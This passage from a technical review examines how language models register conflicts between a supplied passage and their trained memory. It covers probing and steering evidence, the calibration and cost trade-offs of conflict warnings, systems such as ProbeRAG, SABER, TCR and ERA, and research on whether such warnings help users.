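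Human labels gave values of $\Delta$ between −0.022 and +0.013 for the four smaller models. These values support the main finding better than the automated scores do, but humans labelled only 450 pairs of responses in total, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. For the larger models, human raters confirmed that most responses acknowledging the contradiction still ended in dangerous advice, though they had few cases to judge.

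Yu and colleagues then trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the third turn to predict whether its advice at the fourth would be dangerous. The best probe was 64.5% accurate, at layer 0. They interpret this as information about danger that the model represents but does not use. It is weak evidence of suppressed awareness for several reasons:

- The label is the danger of later advice according to an automated judge. No probe was trained to tell contradictory documents from consistent ones, so even a perfect score would not show that the model had registered a contradiction.
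- At layer 0 the activations encode little more than the words in the prompt. With only six scenarios, a probe could do better than chance by recognising the topic, if advice on some topics tends to receive worse ratings.
- The judge rated 67% of this model's recommendations dangerous, so unless Yu and colleagues balanced the two classes, always predicting danger would have beaten the probe.
- The score fell in deeper layers. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the information never reaches the layers that choose an action, but a signal based on topic or wording could fade in the same way.

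Yu and colleagues also found that the model's attention to words such as "however" and "conflicting" was two to four times as high in dangerous responses as in safe ones. This result came from 100 examples, and attention to a word doesn't show what the model does with the information. They describe all of this evidence as correlational.

### Whether the signal reaches the answer

One explanation for why a model does not report a conflict is that it registers the conflict in its activations, but the information never influences the layers that write the response. The separate directions that Assefa and Cho found are consistent with this explanation, which they tested by steering the model. They selected 109 items that Qwen could not answer from memory and had answered from one document, despite the instruction to describe conflicts. Adding the disclosure direction at layer 17 made Qwen mention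 the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, meant to stop it from relying on one document, raised this to 46, while 56 answers remained one-sided.

The model could therefore report the conflict, but this doesn't show that it had already detected the conflict and was withholding it. The direction came from comparing responses that disclosed a conflict with responses that didn't, so it may only make the model more likely to begin with "the documents disagree." Steering the model on documents that agree would test this. If it then reports conflicts that don't exist, the direction represents a style of answer rather than knowledge of a conflict.

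For models that write out their reasoning, the traces are mostly evidence against the explanation that information about the conflict never reaches the part of the model that generates text. When the Qwen agents mentioned a conflict in their reasoning, the information had evidently reached that part and was lost later, between the reasoning and the final answer. Models that answer immediately, such as Llama3-8B in the original probe experiments, leave no traces to check. Testing the explanation for them would require a causal test of the conflict signal, which no one has yet run.

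### Room to comment

The format of a task can make it almost impossible for a model to report a conflict. In Pandey's study, 887 runs ended with the agent calling a tool, and 876 of those contained no other text. An agent in a real product usually gets another turn after the tool responds and could mention the conflict then, so the figure may reflect where the benchmark stopped more than how the models behave. But of the 506 responses that contained text, 354 (70%) also left the conflict out.

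Lee and colleagues prompted the model to respond in the first person as someone who held both roles, so it would have had to break character to point out that the roles were incompatible.

The tax study shows that format isn't the whole explanation. The models could return only a number or "null", and the prompt told them to use "null" if the facts did not determine the answer. The four most accurate models did so in 27% to 92% of cases with a missing fact, but rarely when facts contradicted each other. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing income stops the calculation, while two conflicting filing statuses still give the model a value to use at every step. They did not record the models' reasoning, so this remains a guess.

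Luo and colleagues' models had several sentences to mention the conflict, but most didn't. Having the model compare the context with its memory as part of the answer seems to work better. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a format in which the model states what is in the context, what is in its memory, and whether the two conflict. With this format, a Qwen model stated a conflict in 49.7% of its remaining wrong answers, and a Llama model did so in 38.3%. They also reported a conflict for 12.7% and 14.2%, respectively, of the prompts where the context was right.

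### Training for direct answers and deference

Developers train assistants to be helpful, which often means answering directly and trusting the material a user supplies. A model trained this way might leave out a contradiction it has registered because raters preferred simpler answers. The evidence for this is mostly indirect.

Sadowski and Chudziak cite AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions on which additional training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. However, unanswerable questions usually lack information rather than contain a contradiction. In the tax study, the four models that reason step by step were the four that most often returned the original answer despite the contradiction. They were also far better at the arithmetic, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability.

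Differences between models on the same prompts also suggest that developers' choices affect whether models report contradictions. Muse warned users in about half of the search runs in which it adopted corrupted results, and without Muse the overall warning rate falls from 4.2% to 1.5%. When Luo and colleagues embedded their false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. The task format can't explain these differences because it was the same for every model. Training is a likely cause, but the models also differ in size and in what they know.

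A change to the prompt gives more direct evidence that deference suppresses reports. Pandey added a rule that the instruction file takes absolute precedence over the user's stored note. In the original order without the rule, GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask about the conflict in 31 of 79 responses that contained text. With the rule, it did so in 11 of 53. The rule makes asking partly unnecessary because it specifies which source to follow, but a user whose note forbids an action might still want to know that the agent is about to take it.

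### What the probe detects

A model's failure to report a contradiction is evidence of latent knowledge only if the probe detects a contradiction. Experiments that compare a probe with a verbal report on the same items show how easily this inference can fail.

Choo and colleagues tested whether models represent what a request requires: looking something up, processing information, or changing something in the outside world. For Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes at the last prompt token got all three labels right on 94.0% of 920 requests. The model, given the definitions and four examples, did so on 68.0%. The probes were right and the model wrong on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse happened on 3.6%. For three other models, the gap in accuracy was 25 to 38 points.

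But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had to apply the researchers' definitions from a short prompt. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, trained on the same requests, scored 83.3%, which beat the verbal reports of all four models. A classifier can therefore outperform a model's own report without detecting anything in the model's internal state. A fairer estimate of what the activations add is the probes' lead over the best text-only classifier, which was 8 points for Llama. The lead was larger on requests with deliberately misleading wording, where the probes scored 60.5% and the best text-only classifier 38.6%.

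*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an even larger gap, on the logical validity of arguments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to all 1,200 items, half of which were invalid, so its answers did not distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.964. When the experiment removed the premises, so that validity could not be determined, a probe still reached 0.817, because invalid conclusions tended to sound less plausible on their own. With premises from a different item, it reached 0.828. The full probe's lead over these controls shows that the model represented something about validity that it never expressed, but much less than comparing 0.964 with chance would suggest.

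The same could be true of a conflict probe. If part of its score comes from how implausible the swapped passages sound, that part does not reflect a contradiction the model could report.

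## Using the signal for warnings and abstention

A model that answers "Taiwan" may never mention that it learned "Germany". Zhao, Du and colleagues built their probe hoping that software around the model could report the conflict. Instead, later systems mostly use such signals to make the model follow the passage, to choose between the passage and memory, or to train the model to answer "I don't know".

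### The parts of a warning system

A warning system needs five parts. The numbers in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Part | What it does | Taiwan prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | supplies the vector to read, for example from a middle layer at the last prompt token | layer 14, last token |
| Probe | turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | converts the score into the probability of a conflict in real use | 0.32 |
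| Threshold | sets the probability above which the system acts | 0.09 |
| Action | changes what the user sees | adds a warning |

A system that reads the signal at the last prompt token can act before the user sees an answer. Long answers need a reading at each new token, as in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, because a conflict may start to affect the answer only partway through.

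The mildest action is to tell the user that the document and the model's training disagree. Showing both answers is more useful, but it requires a second run without the passage, because the probe outputs only a score, not the remembered answer. The system could also search again, which helps if the first passage was bad. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but also withholds a passage that may have been right.

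### How many warnings would be correct

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions and 5% of the passages contradict the model's memory. Suppose also that the probe catches 90% of conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90% of agreeing passages (its specificity). It then catches 45 of the 50 conflicts, but it also flags 95 of the 950 agreeing passages. Only 45 of the 140 warnings are correct, or 32%. With the same probe and more conflicts, the result is much better:

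| | 5% conflicts | 20% conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts among 1,000 questions | 50 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 45 | 180 |
| False warnings | 95 | 80 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 32% | 69% |

The assumed 90% is generous because it matches the best accuracy that Zhao, Du and colleagues reported, on a balanced set of swapped passages. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, which is closer to the results of the later repeat on the same model, only 17% of warnings would be correct at a conflict rate of 5%.

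There is no good estimate of how often real passages contradict a model's memory. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that roughly 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, but that figure covers conflicts within the retrieved text. The rate of memory conflicts also depends on the product. A search tool for recent news will retrieve many passages that contradict the model's memory, while an encyclopedia assistant will retrieve few.

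Calibration has to account for this rate. If a probe learned from equal numbers of conflicting and agreeing prompts, its output $s$ assumes that half of all passages conflict. If the true share is $\pi$, the corrected probability $p$ follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

An output of 0.90 gives odds of 9 to 1. At a conflict rate of 5%, the odds become $9 \times 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.47$, so the probability of a conflict, $p$, is about 0.32. At a rate of 20%, the same output gives a $p$ of about 0.69.

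The formula works only if the probe's outputs were accurate probabilities on balanced data and a given score is equally strong evidence of a conflict on the product's passages and the training passages. The developer can test this by labelling a sample of real prompts and checking, for instance, whether about 30% of those with a corrected probability of 0.3 contain conflicts. At a conflict rate of 5%, finding 100 conflicts takes about 2,000 labelled prompts.

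### When a warning is worth its cost

A 32% hit rate can still be good enough if missing a conflict is much worse than giving a needless warning. Let $B$ be the cost of a missed conflict and $C$ the cost of a needless warning, and assume that a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of a conflict is $p$, then staying silent has an expected cost of $pB$, and warning has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Warning is cheaper when

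$$(1-p)C < pB, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

With $B = 10$ and $C = 1$, the threshold is $1/11$, or about 0.09. The flagged passages in the first scenario have a 32% chance of being real conflicts, so the system should warn. Over 1,000 questions, the 5 missed conflicts add 50 to the loss and the 95 false warnings add 95, for a total of 145. The total would be 500 if the system never warned and 950 if it always warned.

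If a needless warning is as bad as a missed conflict ($B = C = 1$), the threshold is 0.5 and using the same probe is worse than never warning. The probe's mistakes give a total loss of 100, compared with 50 for never warning.

The threshold of 0.09 applies to the corrected probability. For the output of a probe trained on balanced data, the equivalent threshold is about 0.66 when 5% of passages conflict and about 0.29 when 20% do. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would therefore produce too many warnings at 5% and too few at 20%.

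Each action can have its own threshold. Suppose abstaining without need has a penalty of 5, because the user gets no answer. The threshold for abstention is then $5/15$, or 0.33, so at a 32% chance of conflict the model should give a warning but still answer. An extra search might have a penalty of 0.2, which gives a threshold of about 0.02.

### Warnings that do not take sides

Developers often connect a model to a search system because the model's memory is out of date, so a system that treats the remembered answer as correct would fail in the cases where retrieval is most useful. If a passage names a new chief executive and the model remembers the old one, the conflict probe should respond, and the passage is right. If the passage were right in 70 of 100 conflicts, always restoring the remembered answer would give 70 wrong answers, while always following the passage would give 30.

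Evidence that neither source is reliably better comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions from five conflict datasets, first with no passage and then with one:

| Dataset | Correct from memory | Correct with the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConFiQA | 31.2% | 57.0% |
| ConflictQA | 22.7% | 46.8% |
| ConflictBank | 23.5% | 69.4% |
| TriviaQA | 80.8% | 57.1% |
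| Natural Questions | 41.3% | 46.7% |

These datasets overrepresent conflicts, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, but they show that the better source depends on the dataset. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested a method that filters the context with a linear probe. On four of the five datasets, it scored lower than simply giving the model the passage, and on ConflictBank accuracy fell from 69.4% to 33.8%.

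A source probe can make a warning more specific, since it predicts which source the answer will follow:

| Conflict probe | Source probe | Possible message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conflict | passage | This answer follows the document, which differs from what the model learned. |
| conflict | memory | This answer differs from the document you supplied. |
| no conflict | either | none |

The second message may matter most to someone asking about their own contract or company policy. In the last row there is no conflict, so the source probe's output means little and the system should ignore it. The source probe is mainly useful when the system has to act before the model writes.

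Using both probes compounds their errors. If the source probe is 80% accurate, it identifies the right source for 36 of the 45 real conflicts that the conflict probe catches. Only 36 of the 140 warnings (26%) would then be correct about both the conflict and the source the model followed.

SABER, a system from Zhu and colleagues, judges the memory answer and the passage's answer separately, which avoids the question of which source usually wins. The model answers several times from memory and several times from the passage, writing out its reasoning each time. It then evaluates each piece of reasoning in a further run, and SABER averages the activations from those runs. Two small classifiers, one for each answer, combine these averages with the activation for the question alone to estimate the probability that their answer is correct.

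If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.3 for memory and 0.8 for the passage, SABER returns the passage's answer. If both are 0.3, it can abstain, which a system that only chooses between sources can't do. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer but safer answers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SABER had the highest accuracy on three of the five datasets when it had to answer every question. On Natural Questions it scored 52.1%, compared with 61.2% for a method that fine-tunes the model. Zhu and colleagues report that at any given share of questions answered, SABER made fewer errors than every prompt-based method of abstaining. Its classifiers use the model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct, so SABER doesn't need a signal of conflict specifically.

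### ProbeRAG

ProbeRAG, a three-step system from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (revised in 2026), is the most direct application of a conflict probe.

First, GPT-4o splits the retrieved passage into single-fact statements. A small text encoder compares each statement with the question, and ProbeRAG keeps the ten most similar. The researchers split passages this way because irrelevant text blurred the difference between activations for conflicting and agreeing text.

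Second, the model reads each statement on its own, and a probe classifies the resulting activation. The probe was trained on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, the dataset of original and edited facts. If the probe's output is above 0.5, ProbeRAG wraps the statement in tags that mark it as a conflict.

Third, the researchers fine-tune the model to attend more to tagged statements. They add an attention term to the ordinary training loss:

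$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Attn}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Attn}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and $P$ is the set of pairs where $j$ is in a tagged statement and $i$ is either $j$ or a later token. The attention term falls as the attention weights of these pairs rise. For example, two pairs with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 give $(0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6$. The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.1$. Much larger values reduced accuracy, from 64% at 0.1 to 20% at 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

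The probe lost accuracy when it moved from edited facts to retrieval data, but stayed well above chance:

| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 97% | 87% | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 97% | 83% | 84% | 80% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98% | 87% | 89% | 83% |

This transfer is better than Yen found with a probe trained on NQ-Swap, but the change of task was smaller, since ProbeRAG reduces every passage to short statements like those in MQuAKE. The researchers report only accuracy, not the share of statements that conflict or the rate of false alarms, so a developer couldn't use these figures to predict how many warnings would be correct.

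ConFiQA contains passages with deliberately false facts, and a model scores by answering according to the passage. The table gives exact matches for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that need one fact, questions that need several facts, one of which is false, and questions with several false facts. CANOE is a rival method that also trains on ConFiQA.

| Method | One fact | Several facts, one false | Several false facts |
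| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with the whole passage | 49.0% | 41.3% | 22.5% |
| CANOE | 77.7% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| ProbeRAG without its probe | 86.4% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

ProbeRAG gains 43 to 65 points over the unmodified model, but the probe accounts for only 5 to 8 of those points. The version without the probe is still trained on 13,500 ConFiQA examples that reward following the passage, and this training probably produces most of the improvement.

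The probe matters more on FaithEval, where F1 was 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, and 74.4 with the standard probe. The benefit comes from accurate flags, since tagging statements at random did not help.

ProbeRAG uses the flag to make the model follow the passage and doesn't tell the user about the conflict. One example in the paper asks what will most likely result from testing building designs under earthquake conditions. The passage gives faster construction as the main benefit. The probe flags this as a conflict, and the fine-tuned model answers "Buildings will be built faster." The benchmark counts this answer as correct because it matches the passage. An engineer would probably rather know that the passage contradicts what the model learned.

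Software could use the same probe to warn users by showing them the tagged statements. Users could then see which sentence the model's memory contradicts, which is more specific than a flag on the whole prompt.

### What the t-SNE plot can establish

The researchers call their two clusters of activations linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide them. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture of high-dimensional data designed to keep nearby points together, which can distort the data's shape. If agreeing activations formed a ball and conflicting ones formed a shell around it, t-SNE might show two separate clusters even though no flat boundary divides the original activations.

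Their probe doesn't show that the two groups of activations are linearly separable either, because it has three layers with nonlinear steps between them and can learn a curved boundary. They also measure how far apart the groups are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It tends to rise with depth, but distributions can differ without being linearly separable. A logistic regression on the same activations, evaluated on held-out statements, would test the claim. The plot is not evidence for linear separability, though the claim is plausible because such probes have worked on NQ-Swap.

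### Seeing through the Conflict and ERA

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TCR that gives the model three numbers before it answers. The first two measure how similar the question and passage are in meaning and how consistent they are in fact. Both come from separate text encoders. The third estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory. It is the only one that may come from the answering model's activations, since Ye and colleagues take the method for it from earlier work on hidden states.

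TCR turns the three numbers into a vector and places it in front of the prompt, together with 20 trainable vectors. The user never sees a warning, though a developer could in principle display the numbers.

On a test set of conflicting statements built from Wikidata, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3 and an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 71.2 and 0.779 for prompting the model. TCR's encoders are trained on statements paired with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences, so they learn to recognise contradictions between two texts and do not directly measure conflict with the model's memory. In use, they compare the passage with the question. The question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" makes no claim for the Taiwan passage to contradict, so the factual score should give little information about what the model remembers.

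When a model had answered a question wrongly from memory and the passage contained the right answer, TCR raised the rate of correct answers by 26 to 28 points compared with prompting, in three models and on two datasets. The abstract gives a smaller gain of 21.4 points.

The results table, as printed, doesn't support the abstract's claim that TCR reduced harmful overrides from misleading passages by 29.3 points. The table marks lower values as better, but shows overrides rising from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama-3-8B on one dataset. It also highlights the highest values as the best, and the ablation study treats a fall as a loss, so the column may instead record how often models resisted the passage.

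Ye and colleagues also suggest trusting the model's memory when the answerability estimate is above 0.7. Models replaced their remembered answer with the passage's in 4% of such cases, compared with about 42% when the estimate was below 0.3. But a model can be just as confident about a fact that changed after its training, so this rule would reject passages that give the updated fact.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses activations more directly, with the goal of abstention. It sorts each question by whether the model can answer it from memory and whether the retrieved passages contain the right answer. If neither source has the answer, training rewards "I don't know", even over a correct guess. In the other three cases, it rewards the correct answer.

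Two small classifiers predict which of the four cases applies. One reads the hidden states for the question with its passages, and the other reads those for the question alone. Each divides a total of 1 between "the passages support an answer", "they do not" and "uncertain". Writing these shares as $m(S)$, $m(U)$ and $m(\Omega)$, the conflict score is

$$\kappa = m^{\text{param}}(S)\,m^{\text{rag}}(U) + m^{\text{param}}(U)\,m^{\text{rag}}(S).$$

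Suppose the question-only classifier assigns 0.1 to support, 0.5 to no support and 0.4 to uncertainty, while the one with access to the passages assigns 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Then $\kappa = 0.1 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Training gives more weight to examples with a high $\kappa$ and low uncertainty about the passages, so this one would have a weight of $1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 1.18$.

This score measures whether the two classifiers disagree about the passages, which one classifier hasn't seen. It doesn't signal conflict in the way a conflict probe does. For the Taiwan passage, the correct classification is "known from memory, not in the passages". If both classifiers get this right, they agree completely and $\kappa$ is 0, even though the passage contradicts the model's memory.

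Shin and colleagues compared ERA with several other methods on questions from three datasets. The strongest of the other methods was DTA, which also trains models to abstain. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were right.

| Model | Method | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Abstention F1 | Overall F1 |
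| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | DTA | 0.596 | 0.481 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Llama3.1-8B | ERA | 0.759 | 0.506 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DTA | 0.476 | 0.566 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | ERA | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.520 | 0.545 |

ERA has the best overall balance, but about half of the Llama model's refusals were on questions it should have answered, while the Qwen model still answered 59% of the questions it should have declined. Removing the question-only classifier lowered the abstention score, so comparing the two heads seems to help even though the comparison doesn't measure rival answers.

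### Checking the text instead

A developer can look for a conflict without reading activations, most simply by telling the model to abstain if the passage is inadequate. Setiawan tested this on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using questions whose passages lacked the answer and questions with one entity-swapped passage among four irrelevant ones.

With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing. When a passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking them to reason first about whether the evidence was sufficient made little difference. Setiawan attributes this to the prompt making the model check whether the passage contains an answer, and the swapped passage does contain one.

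Stricter prompts can also make models abstain too often. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that models may answer from passages or from memory, telling models to answer only from the context made them decline many questions they could have answered.

A more direct check is to ask the question again without the passage and compare the answers. Setiawan's system abstains if the model is at least 50% confident in its answer without the passage and the two answers share too few words. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. Some of that loss comes from the rule itself, which requires a word-overlap score of 0.8 and so treats "Wilson" and "Woodrow Wilson", which score 0.67, as a conflict. The rule also abstains whenever a correct passage disagrees with a confident but wrong memory.

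Setiawan's second check uses a text-entailment model, a small classifier that decides whether one text supports or contradicts another. The classifier compares each passage with the sentence "The answer to [question] is [closed-book answer]", and the system abstains if any passage contradicts it. This recovered many of the lost correct answers. It failed when the model's memory and the passage shared the same wrong answer, and a conflict probe would also miss these cases because there is no contradiction to detect.

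A context-memory conflict is roughly a disagreement between the passage and the model's closed-book answer, so comparing the two measures almost directly what a conflict probe estimates. The probe is faster and uses less compute, and it might also catch some cases in which the model encodes a fact that it doesn't produce when asked.

The probe and the closed-book check could work together. In the example with 5% conflicts, the system would run the check only on the 140 flagged questions instead of all 1,000. If the check confirms 90% of the real conflicts among them and wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms, about 40 correct and 19 false warnings remain, so 68% of the warnings are correct instead of 32%. This assumes that the probe and the check make independent mistakes, but an unusually worded passage could mislead both.

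No published study seems to compare a conflict probe with these text-based checks on the same questions. Zhu and colleagues come closest by comparing SABER with prompts that ask the model to judge its own reliability, but SABER uses much more computation than a single probe or prompt.

### Cost, access and maintenance

| Method | What it reads | Extra work for each question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear conflict probe | one activation from the ordinary run | almost none |
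| ProbeRAG | one activation per statement | a call to split the passage and a batched run over the statements |
| TCR | two text encoders and an answerability estimate | generation about 6% slower |
| ERA | hidden states, to compute the conflict score during training | little or none |
| SABER | activations from the question and from written reasoning | several reasoned answers per source, each with an evaluation run |
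| Closed-book comparison | two answers | one short run |
| Entailment check | the closed-book answer and each passage | one short run and one small-model check per passage |

A linear probe on one vector of 4,096 entries needs about 4,096 multiplications, which is negligible next to the model's own computation. By contrast, if SABER sampled five reasoned answers for each source, it would need to generate ten answers, then do ten evaluation runs and one run on the question alone. The ProbeRAG paper acknowledges a noticeable increase in computation. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o for splitting the passages, the Llama 3.1 system's exact matches on FaithEval fell from 64.4% to 59.5%.

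The delay also depends on which steps can run in parallel. A closed-book answer can be generated alongside the main one, so it may add little delay even though it adds computation. A passage has to be split into statements before the probe can run on them.

Customers of a closed model usually can't read its activations, but they can still use the closed-book and entailment checks. The provider could run a probe itself and return a conflict score with each answer.

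Each probe is also specific to one model. An updated version may represent the same conflict in a different direction, and its memory may have changed, so passages that used to conflict with it may now agree. After an update, the developer would have to collect new closed-book answers, relabel the data, retrain the probe and recalibrate the threshold. ProbeRAG's probe uses the original model's activations while a fine-tuned version writes the answer, so the system has to keep both versions available.

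The weak transfer from factual questions to code, and from NQ-Swap to altered biographies, suggests that a probe could fail on a subject it wasn't trained on without any visible sign. Bae and colleagues note that research on context-memory conflict has been largely limited to question answering, so there is little evidence for tasks such as summarising contracts or writing emails. A text-based check also makes mistakes on new topics, but a developer can read the two answers it compared. To detect a probe's failures, the developer could routinely run the closed-book check on a small random sample of questions and watch for falling agreement with the probe.

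### Whether warnings help users

No one appears to have tested a probe-driven conflict warning with users. Research on other kinds of warning suggests that a more accurate probe wouldn't be enough to make such a warning effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people rely on AI advice, describes a randomised online experiment in which 400 participants worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. According to the review, warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and adding friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

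Showing users a probability might not help either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's actual reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Users couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. A conflict warning that shows only a probability, such as "32% chance of a conflict", has the same weakness because it gives users no way to check which answer is right.

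Showing both answers with their sources may work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the model's answer was wrong, participants who saw sources without an explanation were right 31.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for those who saw neither and 17.2% for those who saw only an explanation. Participants also spent longer on the task when they had sources. But the sources were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers left conflicting sources to future work. In a context-memory conflict, the document may be wrong, and the model's memory has no source to show.
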